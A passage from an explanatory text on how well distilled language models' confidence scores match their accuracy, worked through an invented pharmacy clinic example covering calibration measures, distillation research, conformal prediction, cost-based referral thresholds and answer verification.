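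$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Here are the three measures for the clinic's 100 answers, with two other sets of scores for comparison:

| Scores on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the student gave them | 0.08 | 0.202 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.55, matching each group's accuracy | 0 | 0.195 | 0.64 |

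A student that gave every answer a confidence of 0.7 would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because 70 of the 100 answers are right, but its scores wouldn't help the pharmacist choose which answers to double-check. A vendor who reports only the ECE could be selling such a model. Correcting the scores to match each group's accuracy removes the calibration error but doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. That ranking matters most to a user who accepts only the answers above some threshold.

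The ECE is also unreliable on small tests. If 48 of 60 answers in a group are right, the true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%. In a group that size, even a perfectly calibrated student's accuracy would typically differ from its confidence by about three points through luck alone. Because the ECE ignores the direction of each difference, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

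### Where a score can come from

The clinic's 87% could come from at least three sources.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens in its answer. When the answer is a single letter, a developer can use this probability directly. For longer answers, the developer can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, but this gives long answers low scores merely for being long. Another option is to average over the tokens.

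The student could also write its confidence in its response, for example as "87%" or "almost certain". This works with any language model and takes almost no extra computation, but the numbers tend to be high and to vary little. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose a confidence band around either 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of its answers to trivia questions. It got 72% of them right. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, cite an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would commit to an answer than of whether the answer was right.

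A third possibility is agreement among repeated samples. The clinic could measure this itself, because it needs only the text of the answers. It would ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how the model chooses tokens, and count the share of runs that give the most common answer. This would cost ten times as much as asking once. It would be useless if the vendor had set the model to always choose its most probable token, because all ten runs would then agree whatever the question.

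When a student model writes nothing before its answer, agreement across repeated runs adds little information beyond the token probability. Each run samples from the same softmax probabilities, so if "B" has a probability of 0.87, about 87% of runs will return B. Ten runs take extra compute and give only a rough estimate of a number the vendor could read directly. If a model writes a reasoning trace first, each run may follow different reasoning, so agreement and token probability can differ widely.

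### How distillation changes confidence

A distilled model trained on its teacher's answers learns to predict what the teacher would answer. If it gives answer B a probability of 87%, this means at best that there is an 87% chance the teacher would choose B. That is the same as an 87% chance of B being right only if the teacher is never wrong. Distillation can add further errors, which depend on what the developer takes from the teacher.

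*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) examines the common practice of collecting one sampled answer from the teacher for each question. If a teacher answers the warfarin question with ibuprofen 70% of the time and codeine 30% of the time, the training set will contain only one of these answers, with nothing to indicate that the teacher might have given the other. A student that fits its training examples closely may learn that answer as a certainty. If the developer repeated the process with fresh samples, about seven in ten students would learn to say ibuprofen and three in ten codeine. Together, the students would reproduce the teacher's uncertainty, but each one would give the same answer every time, even if that answer was wrong.

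Cui and Pei express this with entropy, $H$, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over the possible answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(p^{s})\big] \;\le\; H\big(\mathbb{E}[p^{s}]\big) \;\le\; H(p^{t})$$

On average, a student's answers are no more varied than the pooled answers of all students. This is always true because entropy is concave, but extending the comparison from the pool to the teacher requires an assumption. Cui and Pei tested that assumption by sampling responses and measuring how much they differed in meaning, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts. In principle, the problem should be smaller for common types of question. If the training set contains hundreds of near-identical warfarin questions, about 70% of them will have ibuprofen as the answer, and a student that cannot memorise each one should learn the split.

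To test the effect on language models, Cui and Pei used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a smaller version. They asked the teacher and student each question ten times and compared the spread of their responses. When students had trained on one teacher answer per question, the teacher's spread accounted for only 7% of the variation in the student's spread across questions. Using five answers per question and giving more weight to whichever model was less variable raised this to 15%. This was no better than the result for a student trained on the reference answers without any teacher, which also reached 15%.

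Distillation may not always make the spread of answers too narrow. Cui and Pei report narrower distributions when they sampled the teacher's answers, but in a separate test with fixed teacher answers, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. It is safer to conclude that a distilled student's consistency across its own answers is weak evidence of how uncertain its teacher was.

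The clinic's student resembles the students in a simpler experiment in the same paper, which were classifiers trained only on their teacher's top choice. When the task was to predict the type of forest on a plot of land from its terrain, a simple statistical teacher and its student had almost the same accuracy, 71.8% and 71.7%, but the teacher's average entropy was 0.80 and the student's was 0.41. With 10,000 test plots, these averages are precise enough to show that the student lost about half of its teacher's uncertainty without becoming more accurate. Cui and Pei do not count the difference as significant because the ranges around the two averages overlap, but those ranges describe how much entropy varies between plots, not how precise the averages are. A drop is to be expected, because a teacher that is split 60–40 between two forest types produces the same training label as a teacher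 that is sure. The drop was small or absent on some of the easier tasks.

The soft-label loss keeps the 60–40 split, but it also passes on any overconfidence in the teacher's probabilities. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) measured this on five-option algebra word problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was an 86-million-parameter classifier that writes no reasoning. Brown and Russell also trained a probe, a small network that predicts the right option from the teacher's internal activations. In their method, PROBE-KD, a second student learns from the probe's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

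| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student that learned from the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student that learned from the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The probe was more accurate than the teacher, so the teacher's activations evidently contained information that its output probabilities did not reflect well. Brown and Russell attribute this to the output layer, which learns to predict the next word in all kinds of text and is therefore poorly suited to choosing between A and E.

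Brown and Russell conclude that ordinary distillation transfers miscalibration. That is a fair reading, although the student's gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller than its teacher's, and a small network may become overconfident on a hard task whatever it learns from. Each gap is only a lower bound on the ECE, because overconfident and underconfident answers can cancel in an average. Random guessing would get 20% of these questions right, so neither student knew much algebra. The result comes from one set of questions, and the clinic's student is presumably much better at pharmacy than these students were at algebra.

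A well-calibrated teacher would not solve the problem by itself, because students are usually less accurate than their teachers. In the earlier example, the teacher is 95% accurate and the student agrees with it on 90% of questions. If the teacher is perfectly calibrated and the student copies its confidence exactly, the student will be 95% confident on average, but its accuracy could be as low as 85%. A similar effect may explain the remaining gap in PROBE-KD, where the student's accuracy was about 21 points below the probe's but its confidence was only 16.5 points lower.

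The confidence of students that write out their reasoning also fails to match their accuracy, though the mismatch is harder to measure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a later student that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Another AI model rated how decisively each reasoning step was worded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers derived an internal confidence score from the token probabilities. On two collections of very difficult expert questions, the student was less accurate than its teacher but sounded more decisive and had higher internal confidence. On one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, its decisiveness averaged 0.68, and it answered 6.3% of the questions correctly.

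Neither of these scores is a probability of being right, so they do not give a calibration error. The researchers also ran the teacher in a quantised version. They mainly studied whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence. By that standard, the student did slightly better than the teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, because it was sure of its answers and sounded sure. Such a match does very little to help a user judge whether an answer is right.

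Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 can also make a model sound less sure. Gani and colleagues tested a Llama model before and after fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, even though its token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Across the models in the study, decisive wording correlated moderately with token-based confidence (0.63) and hardly at all with agreement among repeated samples (0.10). A "perhaps" in a distilled model's trace is therefore weak evidence that the model is uncertain.

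### Whether losing the reasoning costs calibration

Yoon and colleagues give the best evidence that written reasoning improves confidence scores. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same base models on six sets of questions, and asked each model to choose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The results for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places on every measure, which looks like a copying error, so the true count may be slightly different. Two of the sets contained factual questions, on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy, so the improvement did not come only from getting more answers right.

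One of the six was DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled student. Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of its reasoning and had it answer the same trivia questions again:

| Reasoning that the student had | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Trace without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Trace without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
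| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without its reasoning trace, the student lost three points of accuracy and its expected calibration error (ECE) more than tripled. The trace seems to help because it considers other answers, since a trace that argued straight for one conclusion produced an ECE no better than having no trace. When the researchers removed the trace's hedging phrases, the student gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%. Those scores were worse calibrated but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

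Slow, exploratory reasoning could also improve calibration in non-reasoning models. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three examples of such reasoning, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing reasoning models to continue for longer did not reliably help.

These results may overstate the loss for the clinic's student, which has answered directly from the start. A model that has learned to reason before it answers is in an unfamiliar situation when its reasoning is cut off. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 tasks, once with answers only and once with rationales written by GPT-3.5, and measured confidence as agreement among ten samples. On the five tasks where calibration improved most, the average ECE was 0.122 before this training.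 It fell to 0.059 after training with rationales but rose to 0.506 after training on answers alone.

An ECE of 0.506 is terrible, but those five tasks favour reasoning. Four consist of arithmetic problems, on which rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points, and the fifth consists of science questions. Across all 18 tasks, rationales improved calibration on 12 and lowered accuracy on 11. The changes in accuracy and calibration had a correlation of 0.97. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but there may also be a simpler reason. If a model gives much the same answer every time, its agreement stays near 100% and its ECE is roughly its error rate, so anything that raises accuracy also lowers the ECE. The large improvements in calibration on arithmetic may therefore reflect the model's ability to do arithmetic more than its ability to recognise its own mistakes.

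Another experiment appears to contradict both of these. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten samples remained reliable and often improved, while results for the models' self-reported confidence were mixed. The main results concern ranking, so they do not by themselves show that token probabilities became less calibrated, though the proposed explanation suggests they would.

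This happens because a trace usually settles the answer before the model states it. In one of the paper's examples, a model measures an object in a picture as 3 inches long when the right answer is 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the trace approaches that conclusion, and ends up higher than the model's confidence without reasoning. The answer token is then easy to predict, because the model is only repeating what it has already written. Longer traces went with lower confidence on average, so length does not seem to be the cause.

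A little probability theory shows why agreement escapes this problem. If $x$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $r$ a possible reasoning trace, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

A token probability read after the trace is $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given the single trace the model wrote. Agreement across repeated runs estimates $P(a \mid x)$, which averages over all possible traces, because every run draws a new one. If six traces in ten lead a distilled model to ibuprofen and four lead it to codeine, and after any trace the model assigns 99% probability to the corresponding answer letter, then the token probability is 0.99 every time, but agreement is about 0.6.

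The experiments are therefore compatible, since each used a different source of confidence. Yoon and colleagues measured stated confidence, which improves when the model considers alternatives. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement, which improved mainly where reasoning made the answers better. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning makes token probabilities less reliable, and that these probabilities often ranked answers best of all when the models did not reason. So a student that answers directly does not have to be worse at signalling its errors, provided its vendor uses the right source for the score. If the clinic's 87% is the softmax probability of "B", it may well rank the answers usefully, even if it is too high. If the student writes the 87% as text, it has no reasoning to base the number on, and the clinic should trust it less. The clinic also could not judge the quality of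 any reasoning from better scores, since in at least one medical study calibration improved while the written traces got worse.

### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the easiest fix. It uses the softmax function from the start of this subject, but the developer applies the temperature to the student's logits after training and leaves the student itself unchanged. The developer collects questions with known answers that the student did not train on, then chooses the value of $T$ that gives those answers the highest overall probability. In the warfarin example, a temperature of 2 lowers the score for ibuprofen from 0.87 to 0.67, which is about right if two-thirds of such answers are correct. The order of the options stays the same, so the student's answers and accuracy do not change.

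The clinic cannot do this without the logits, but it can make a conversion table from its own test results. In the example of 100 questions, the pharmacist would read the student's 90% as 80% and its 60% as 55%. The table needs a reasonable number of tested answers at each confidence level, and the clinic has to remake it whenever the vendor changes the model.

Both methods rescale an existing score, and Xi and colleagues argue that this is why they often fail on new questions. If a stated confidence mostly reflects how readily the model commits to an answer, a correction that works on one set of questions may be wrong for a set with a different mix of easy and hard ones. Rescaling also adds no information about which answers are right. If a clinic corrects its scores on routine questions and then starts asking mainly about warfarin, the correction will probably become less accurate.

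A vendor can instead improve what the student learns from. Collecting several teacher answers for each question is simple, though Cui and Pei's results suggest that it helps only modestly. PROBE-KD gave a larger improvement, but it needs the teacher's internal activations, so it can't be used when the developer can reach the teacher only through a text service. Its main version also needs questions with known answers to train the probe.

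Xi and colleagues use a probe to correct the confidence that a model states about its own answers. Their method, probe-guided self-distillation, works as follows:

1. The model answers thousands of trivia questions, 20 times each, writing a reasoning trace, an answer and a confidence score every time.
2. A probe takes the model's internal state at the point between the trace and the answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is right. The researchers train the probe beforehand on answers that they have marked.
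3. The probe's estimate replaces every confidence figure in the text. The rest of the trace stays the same.
4. Another AI model checks that the wording still fits the new figure. It would reject a trace that calls the answer "definitely true" and then gives it 35%.
5. The base version of the same model trains on the surviving text, and the probe is no longer needed.

In one case, the model answered with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the confidence to 66%.

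The method reduced the ECE of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia questions like those in its training, and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on three other collections of factual questions. A variant that gives all answers to the same question the same score lowered that average further, to 0.099. The improvement came from the new figures in the training text, because a model trained the same way on its original figures stayed almost as badly calibrated as before.

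Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's estimates with the share of the model's 20 answers to each question that were right. These figures measured accuracy better, but the resulting model was less well calibrated. Their explanation is that the probe's estimates depend on information in the model's internal state, so the model can learn to express them. The measured accuracies partly reflect information that isn't in that state, which the model can only memorise. If this is right, it is another reason to be wary of giving a student its teacher's confidence scores, because those scores describe what the teacher knows.

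An ECE of 0.113 still means that the scores differ from actual accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. The three other collections also contained only factual questions, like the training set. On competition mathematics, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. A model whose confidence was corrected using trivia questions may therefore be miscalibrated on questions about drug interactions.

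The probe was also much better at predicting which questions the model could answer than at identifying which of the model's answers to the same question was right. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as taking a majority vote. If the clinic's student model recommended ibuprofen on one run and codeine on the next, even a probe this good would be little help in choosing between them.

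## When to accept, withhold or refer an answer

Even if the clinic's scores are calibrated, whether the pharmacist should act on "B, 87%" depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time or money it would take to get the answer elsewhere.

### A threshold from costs

Say that an error costs the clinic 20 units and a referral costs 1, where a referral means setting the student's answer aside and asking a source that is always right. If the student's answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $20(1-p)$ on average. The pharmacist should accept when

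$$20(1-p) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.95$$

The threshold for accepting an answer is $1 - c/L$, where $L$ is the loss from an error and $c$ is the loss from a referral. This is a form of Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. At 87%, the expected loss from accepting B is 2.6 units, which exceeds $c$, so the pharmacist should refer the question.

The clinic can use different thresholds for different questions. If confusing two antacids is rated at only 2 units, the threshold is 50%. If a methotrexate error is rated at 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. By the rule of three, the clinic would then need about 3,000 answers at that confidence without an error to show that the score was accurate. It is simpler to refer every methotrexate question, whatever the score.

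Real sources make mistakes too. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey, describe the more general rule, which is to refer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the expert is wrong with probability $e$, the pharmacist should accept when

$$p > 1 - e - \frac{c}{L}$$

If the expert errs on 3% of such questions, the threshold for accepting an answer falls from 95% to 92%, because a referral prevents fewer errors. When a question is hard for everyone, it can be right to accept a rather doubtful answer. The clinic can also withhold the answer and send the patient to a doctor, which has its own drawback.

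All of this assumes the scores are calibrated. If they are eight points too high, as in the earlier example of 100 questions, an answer marked 95% has an 87% chance of being right, and the expected loss from accepting it is 2.6 units instead of 1.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

Accepting only answers above a threshold is called selective answering. Two figures describe how well it works. Coverage is the share of questions on which the clinic accepts the student's answer, and the other figure is the error rate among those accepted answers. Here is an invented student with calibrated scores, on 1,000 questions, with the costs above and a source that is always right:

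| Accept above | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate among accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99 | 9.9% | 1,980 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 39 | 4.6% | 930 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 21 | 3.0% | 720 |
| 0.99 | 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 820 |

A higher threshold usually lowers both figures. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 avoids 20 errors, saving 400 units, but adds 500 referrals, which cost 500 units. At the 0.95 threshold, 97% of the answers the clinic accepts are correct, because 0.95 is only the minimum for accepting an answer.

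A clinic can learn very little from a vendor's error rate without the coverage, because almost any student does very well on the fifth of questions that are easiest for it. How quickly the error rate falls as the threshold rises depends on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. If the scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones at all, a higher threshold only produces more referrals, and the error rate stays near 9.9%.

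### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on calibrated scores. It returns a set of options in place of a single answer, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the right one. Suppose the clinic accepts a 10% miss rate and has 99 questions with known answers that the student did not train on. The vendor would have to supply the student's probability for every option, which the clinic does not see at present. The procedure is then:

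1. For each of the 99 questions, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the student gave to the right option. A high score means that the student underrated the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, $q$. The general rule is to take number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $\alpha$ the target miss rate. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$.
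4. For a new question, include every option whose score would be at most $q$, which means every option with a probability of at least $1-q$.

If $q$ is 0.90, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.10. If a student gives ibuprofen 0.87, paracetamol 0.12 and codeine 0.01, the set is {ibuprofen, paracetamol}.

The reason it works is simple. If the new question comes from the same pool as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It lands in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the set includes the right answer. In symbols, with $\Gamma(x)$ for the set and $y$ for the right answer,

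$$\Pr[\,y \in \Gamma(x)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

(Statisticians call this probability "coverage" too, although it has nothing to do with the share of answers that a user accepts.)

The guarantee is an average over similar questions. If four-fifths of the clinic's questions are about antacids and the rest are about warfarin, the sets could contain the right answer for 95% of the antacid questions but only 70% of the warfarin questions and still average 90%. The clinic could calibrate on warfarin questions separately, but it would need at least nine of them for a 10% error target. With fewer, the score that the rule uses as a cutoff does not exist, and the set has to include every possible answer.

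The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets of one option. A pharmacist might decide to accept an answer whenever it is the only one in the set, but those answers could be right only 85% of the time if larger sets contain the right answer often enough to raise the overall rate to the guaranteed level. The guarantee no longer holds when the questions change, for instance if the clinic starts to treat children.

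The 90% figure is also an average over the calibration questions that the clinic might have drawn. With 99 questions, the long-run figure for any one clinic typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) gives an example where this averaging matters more. Software outlined polyps in medical images, and the aim was to limit how much of a polyp it missed in the worst tenth of images. A related method that met the limit on average over calibration sets met it in only 65% of individual trials. A stricter method, designed to meet the limit in at least 80% of trials, met it in 83% and marked only slightly larger areas.

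A poor student makes the sets too large to be useful, although the guarantee still holds. If the student often gives the right option a tiny probability, the cut-off rises towards 1 and the sets include nearly every option. A set that contains all three painkillers always includes the right answer but doesn't help the pharmacist choose between them. As Huang puts it, a weak model yields "formally valid but uninformatively large prediction sets".

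### Borrowing the teacher's distribution

One response is to use the teacher during calibration. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, apply the same ranking argument to whole probability distributions. They collect questions, which need no answer key, and run both models on each one. They then measure the divergence between the large model's probabilities and the small model's, sort these divergences and take a cut-off $\gamma$ exactly as in step 3. For a new question $x$, they form the credal set, which contains every distribution $q$ close enough to the small model's distribution $p$:

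$$\Gamma(x) = \{\,q : D(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)) \le \gamma\,\}$$

With a 10% target, this set contains the large model's distribution at least 90% of the time, again on average. The large model does not have to run on the new question. A very large set is a reason to withhold the answer.

A user who wants a single probability for each option can calculate it from the set of distributions. The method finds the lowest and highest probability each option has in the set, then moves the same fraction of the way from low to high for every option, with the fraction chosen so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the limits are 0.60 and 0.95 for ibuprofen, 0.05 and 0.30 for paracetamol, and 0 and 0.15 for codeine. The lows add up to 0.65, which is 0.35 short of 1, and the ranges add up to 0.75, so the fraction is $0.35/0.75 \approx 0.47$. Paracetamol gets 0.17, codeine 0.07, and ibuprofen 0.76,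 compared with the student's original 0.87.

The researchers tested this on photographs of aeroplanes, cars and birds, and on pairs of sentences that the model classifies by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With suitable settings, the ECE was about 4% lower on the photographs and 5% lower on the sentences than with the uncorrected small model (presumably percentage points), with almost no loss of accuracy. The method also beat a Bayesian correction that needs little computation, by about 3% and 2%. More accurate small models had smaller credal sets. On the photographs, very high coverage targets made the sets so large that calibration and accuracy got worse.

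These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy, with three options per question. The small models were smaller or quantised networks, not students distilled from the large one. On the sentence task, the researchers also corrected the large model's scores by temperature scaling before using it as the reference. This correction matters because the guarantee concerns the large model's distribution, not the truth, so a credal set can meet it by containing the distribution of a teacher that is confidently wrong about codeine.

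### Referring questions to the teacher

The clinic could also keep the teacher available and send it the questions on which the student is unsure. Take the invented student again, with a threshold of 0.95. The clinic accepts 700 answers at 97% accuracy and refers 300 questions to the teacher, which gets 92% of them right:

$$\frac{700 \times 0.97 + 300 \times 0.92}{1000} = \frac{679 + 276}{1000} = 95.5\%$$

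The student alone would have scored 90.1%. The clinic gains more than five percentage points over that score and pays for the large model on less than a third of the questions.

The threshold of 0.95 is right only if a referral always produces the right answer. For a teacher that errs on 8% of the referred questions, the formula gives $1 - 0.08 - 0.05 = 0.87$, which puts the pharmacist's "B, 87%" exactly at the threshold. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because the teacher's 92% accuracy is an average and it presumably does better on the easier referrals.

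Referral cannot correct answers that the student gets wrong with high confidence. The 21 errors among the 700 accepted answers never reach the teacher, so even a perfect teacher could raise overall accuracy only to 97.9%. An overconfident student makes this worse. If inflated scores push 100 of the 300 doubtful questions above the threshold, and the student gets 74 of them right, overall accuracy drops to 93.7%. The clinic's bill for referrals also falls by a third, so anyone who tracks only the bill could mistake the change for an improvement.

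With distillation, some of the student's confident errors are copied from the teacher, so referring those questions to the teacher would return the same wrong answer. For these questions, the clinic needs a different source, such as a published table of interactions or a person.

Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment*, measured how overconfidence affects referral on the CIFAR-100 photographs, using a lightweight network and a well-calibrated reference network that needs more compute. The lightweight network returns a set of classes, which counts as adequate if the reference network gives it a total probability of at least 80%. The usual rule keeps a question, instead of referring it, whenever the lightweight network's top confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule generally failed to keep the share of adequate sets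 at its target because the lightweight network was highly overconfident.

Their alternative uses questions that both networks have already answered to train a predictor of how much probability the reference network would give to the other network's set of answers. It then ranks new questions together with 500 validation questions by predicted probability, and discards the lowest-ranked until the estimated share of inadequate sets among the rest is low enough. The discarded new questions go to the reference network. This rule met every target from 60% to 95%, and is mathematically guaranteed to do so on average when new questions resemble the old ones.

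That is an advantage over a guessed threshold. But here the reference network sets the standard for "adequate", so the guarantee is a more careful version of the argument from inheritance and has the same weakness. The lower-compute network was also not a distilled student, and the two networks had the same basic architecture.

### Predicting confidence before the answer

If the system could tell from the question alone that the student would fail, it could refer the question without running the student. That would save little computation for the clinic's student, which answers at once, but a good deal for a student that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first.

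In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (July 2026), Kale tested this on five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The "teacher" is a probe that reads the model's internal state after it answers and estimates whether the answer is right. The "student" is a second small predictor that reads the same model's state before it answers and learns to reproduce the teacher's estimate. The table gives the AUROC for three kinds of question, along with the result for an ordinary probe that reads the state before the answer and learns directly from right and wrong answers.

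| Questions | Ordinary probe, before answering | Distilled predictor, before answering | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

On these averages, the distilled predictor makes up between half and three-quarters of the difference between the ordinary early probe and the late probe. (Kale reports 32% to 66%, perhaps because of a different way of averaging over models.) For factual questions, the expected calibration error was 0.161 for the ordinary early probe, 0.133 for the distilled predictor and 0.104 for the late probe. Waiting for the answer multiplied the resources needed to estimate confidence by 2.2 to 2.5.

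Kale also reports that the distilled predictor beats an ordinary early probe with as few as 25 training examples. The comparison favors the distilled predictor, because the late probe that supplied its targets had learned from the full set of marked answers. The predictor worked on new collections of the same kind of question but did much worse on other kinds, so a clinic could not train one on trivia and expect it to work on drug interactions. An AUROC of 0.73 also leaves about 27% of pairs in the wrong order. That may be good enough to decide which questions to send to the expensive model, but it is too weak to decide which answers are safe for a patient.

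### When the student acts over many steps

So far the student has answered one question at a time. Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which use tools and carry out a task in many steps. Suppose the clinic's vendor offers an agent that reviews a patient's whole prescription list. It looks up each drug, checks for interactions, drafts a change and sends it to the doctor.

Calibrated confidence at every step does not add up to calibrated confidence in the result. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed when the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%, yet the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 25% and the task never succeeds. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$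 between their outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The uncertainty grows with the number of steps. If a prescription review has ten steps, each with a 95% success rate, multiplying the rates gives a 60% chance that all ten succeed. The true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Early mistakes tend to cause later ones, which pushes the figure above 60%. An agent that can notice and retry a failed step needs a different calculation, because the task can still succeed after a failure.

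The alternative is to estimate directly, at each point in the task, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Distillation creates a difficulty here that Lin and colleagues call the calibration-transfer gap. Suppose a vendor has such an estimator, $\hat{R}$, which is calibrated for the teacher, and uses it for the student. The gap is the largest difference between the estimate and the student's actual success rate:

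$$\Delta = \sup_{r}\,\big|\Pr(\text{student succeeds} \mid \hat{R} = r) - r\,\big|$$

The estimator's figure can differ from the student's actual success rate for two reasons. Small errors of imitation accumulate, so the student gets into situations that the teacher rarely met and that the estimator's training data barely covers. The student is also less capable, so even in a familiar situation it may fail where the teacher would have recovered. If the teacher completes 90% of reviews from a certain point and the student completes 70%, an estimate that stays at 90% is 20 percentage points too high.

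Nobody seems to know how large the gap is in practice. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and found none that measured it on tasks carried out by a distilled student. Training the student on its own attempts, with the teacher correcting each step, makes training more like the student's actual work and may narrow the gap, but this is also untested.

Their own experiments, on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps, give some reason for caution about agents in general. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the task.

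A referral is most useful before the agent does something that nobody can undo. Two prescription reviews might each have a 30% chance of ending badly, one because the agent is unsure which of two patients the doctor meant, and the other because it has already sent the wrong change to the pharmacy. Asking the doctor would prevent the first error but might come too late for the second. A single risk threshold would treat the two reviews alike, even though a referral may help only the first. A clinic would do better to require approval before every message that changes a prescription, however confident the agent is.

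## Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

The clinic can often verify the student's answer with less effort than it would take to refer the question. Verification means testing whether an answer is right without relying on how the student produced it, so a good test works equally well whether the student reasoned carefully or guessed.

### When checking is easier than solving

A Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. With known methods, solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the grid, while checking time grows much more slowly.

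Checking a factual answer takes roughly the same knowledge as finding it. A person who doesn't know which painkiller is dangerous with warfarin can't tell whether "ibuprofen" is the right answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 language models answer nine kinds of question and then judge answers as correct or incorrect, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. Filtering answers through a second model helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual subjects such as general knowledge and science. Most of the clinic's questions are factual, and a published table of drug interactions makes the answers easy to check because it supplies the missing knowledge.

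Whether an answer is easy to check can also depend on knowing the right trick. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), though Lu and colleagues write that there isn't one. His method tests whether $AB = C$ by choosing a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes far less work than multiplying large matrices again. A wrong $C$ passes this test at most half the time, and it passes ten tests with independently chosen columns less than once in a thousand.

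### What a pass establishes

Suppose a doctor prescribes paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 16 kg, and the student model recommends 10 ml of syrup. (This example and those below are invented.) The pharmacist can check the answer by putting it back into the equation. At 24 mg per ml, 10 ml contains 240 mg, which is 15 mg per kilogram for this child. This rules out an arithmetic error, but it does not show that the equation fits the case. If the syrup on the shelf contains 50 mg per ml, the same 10 ml is more than double the prescribed dose.

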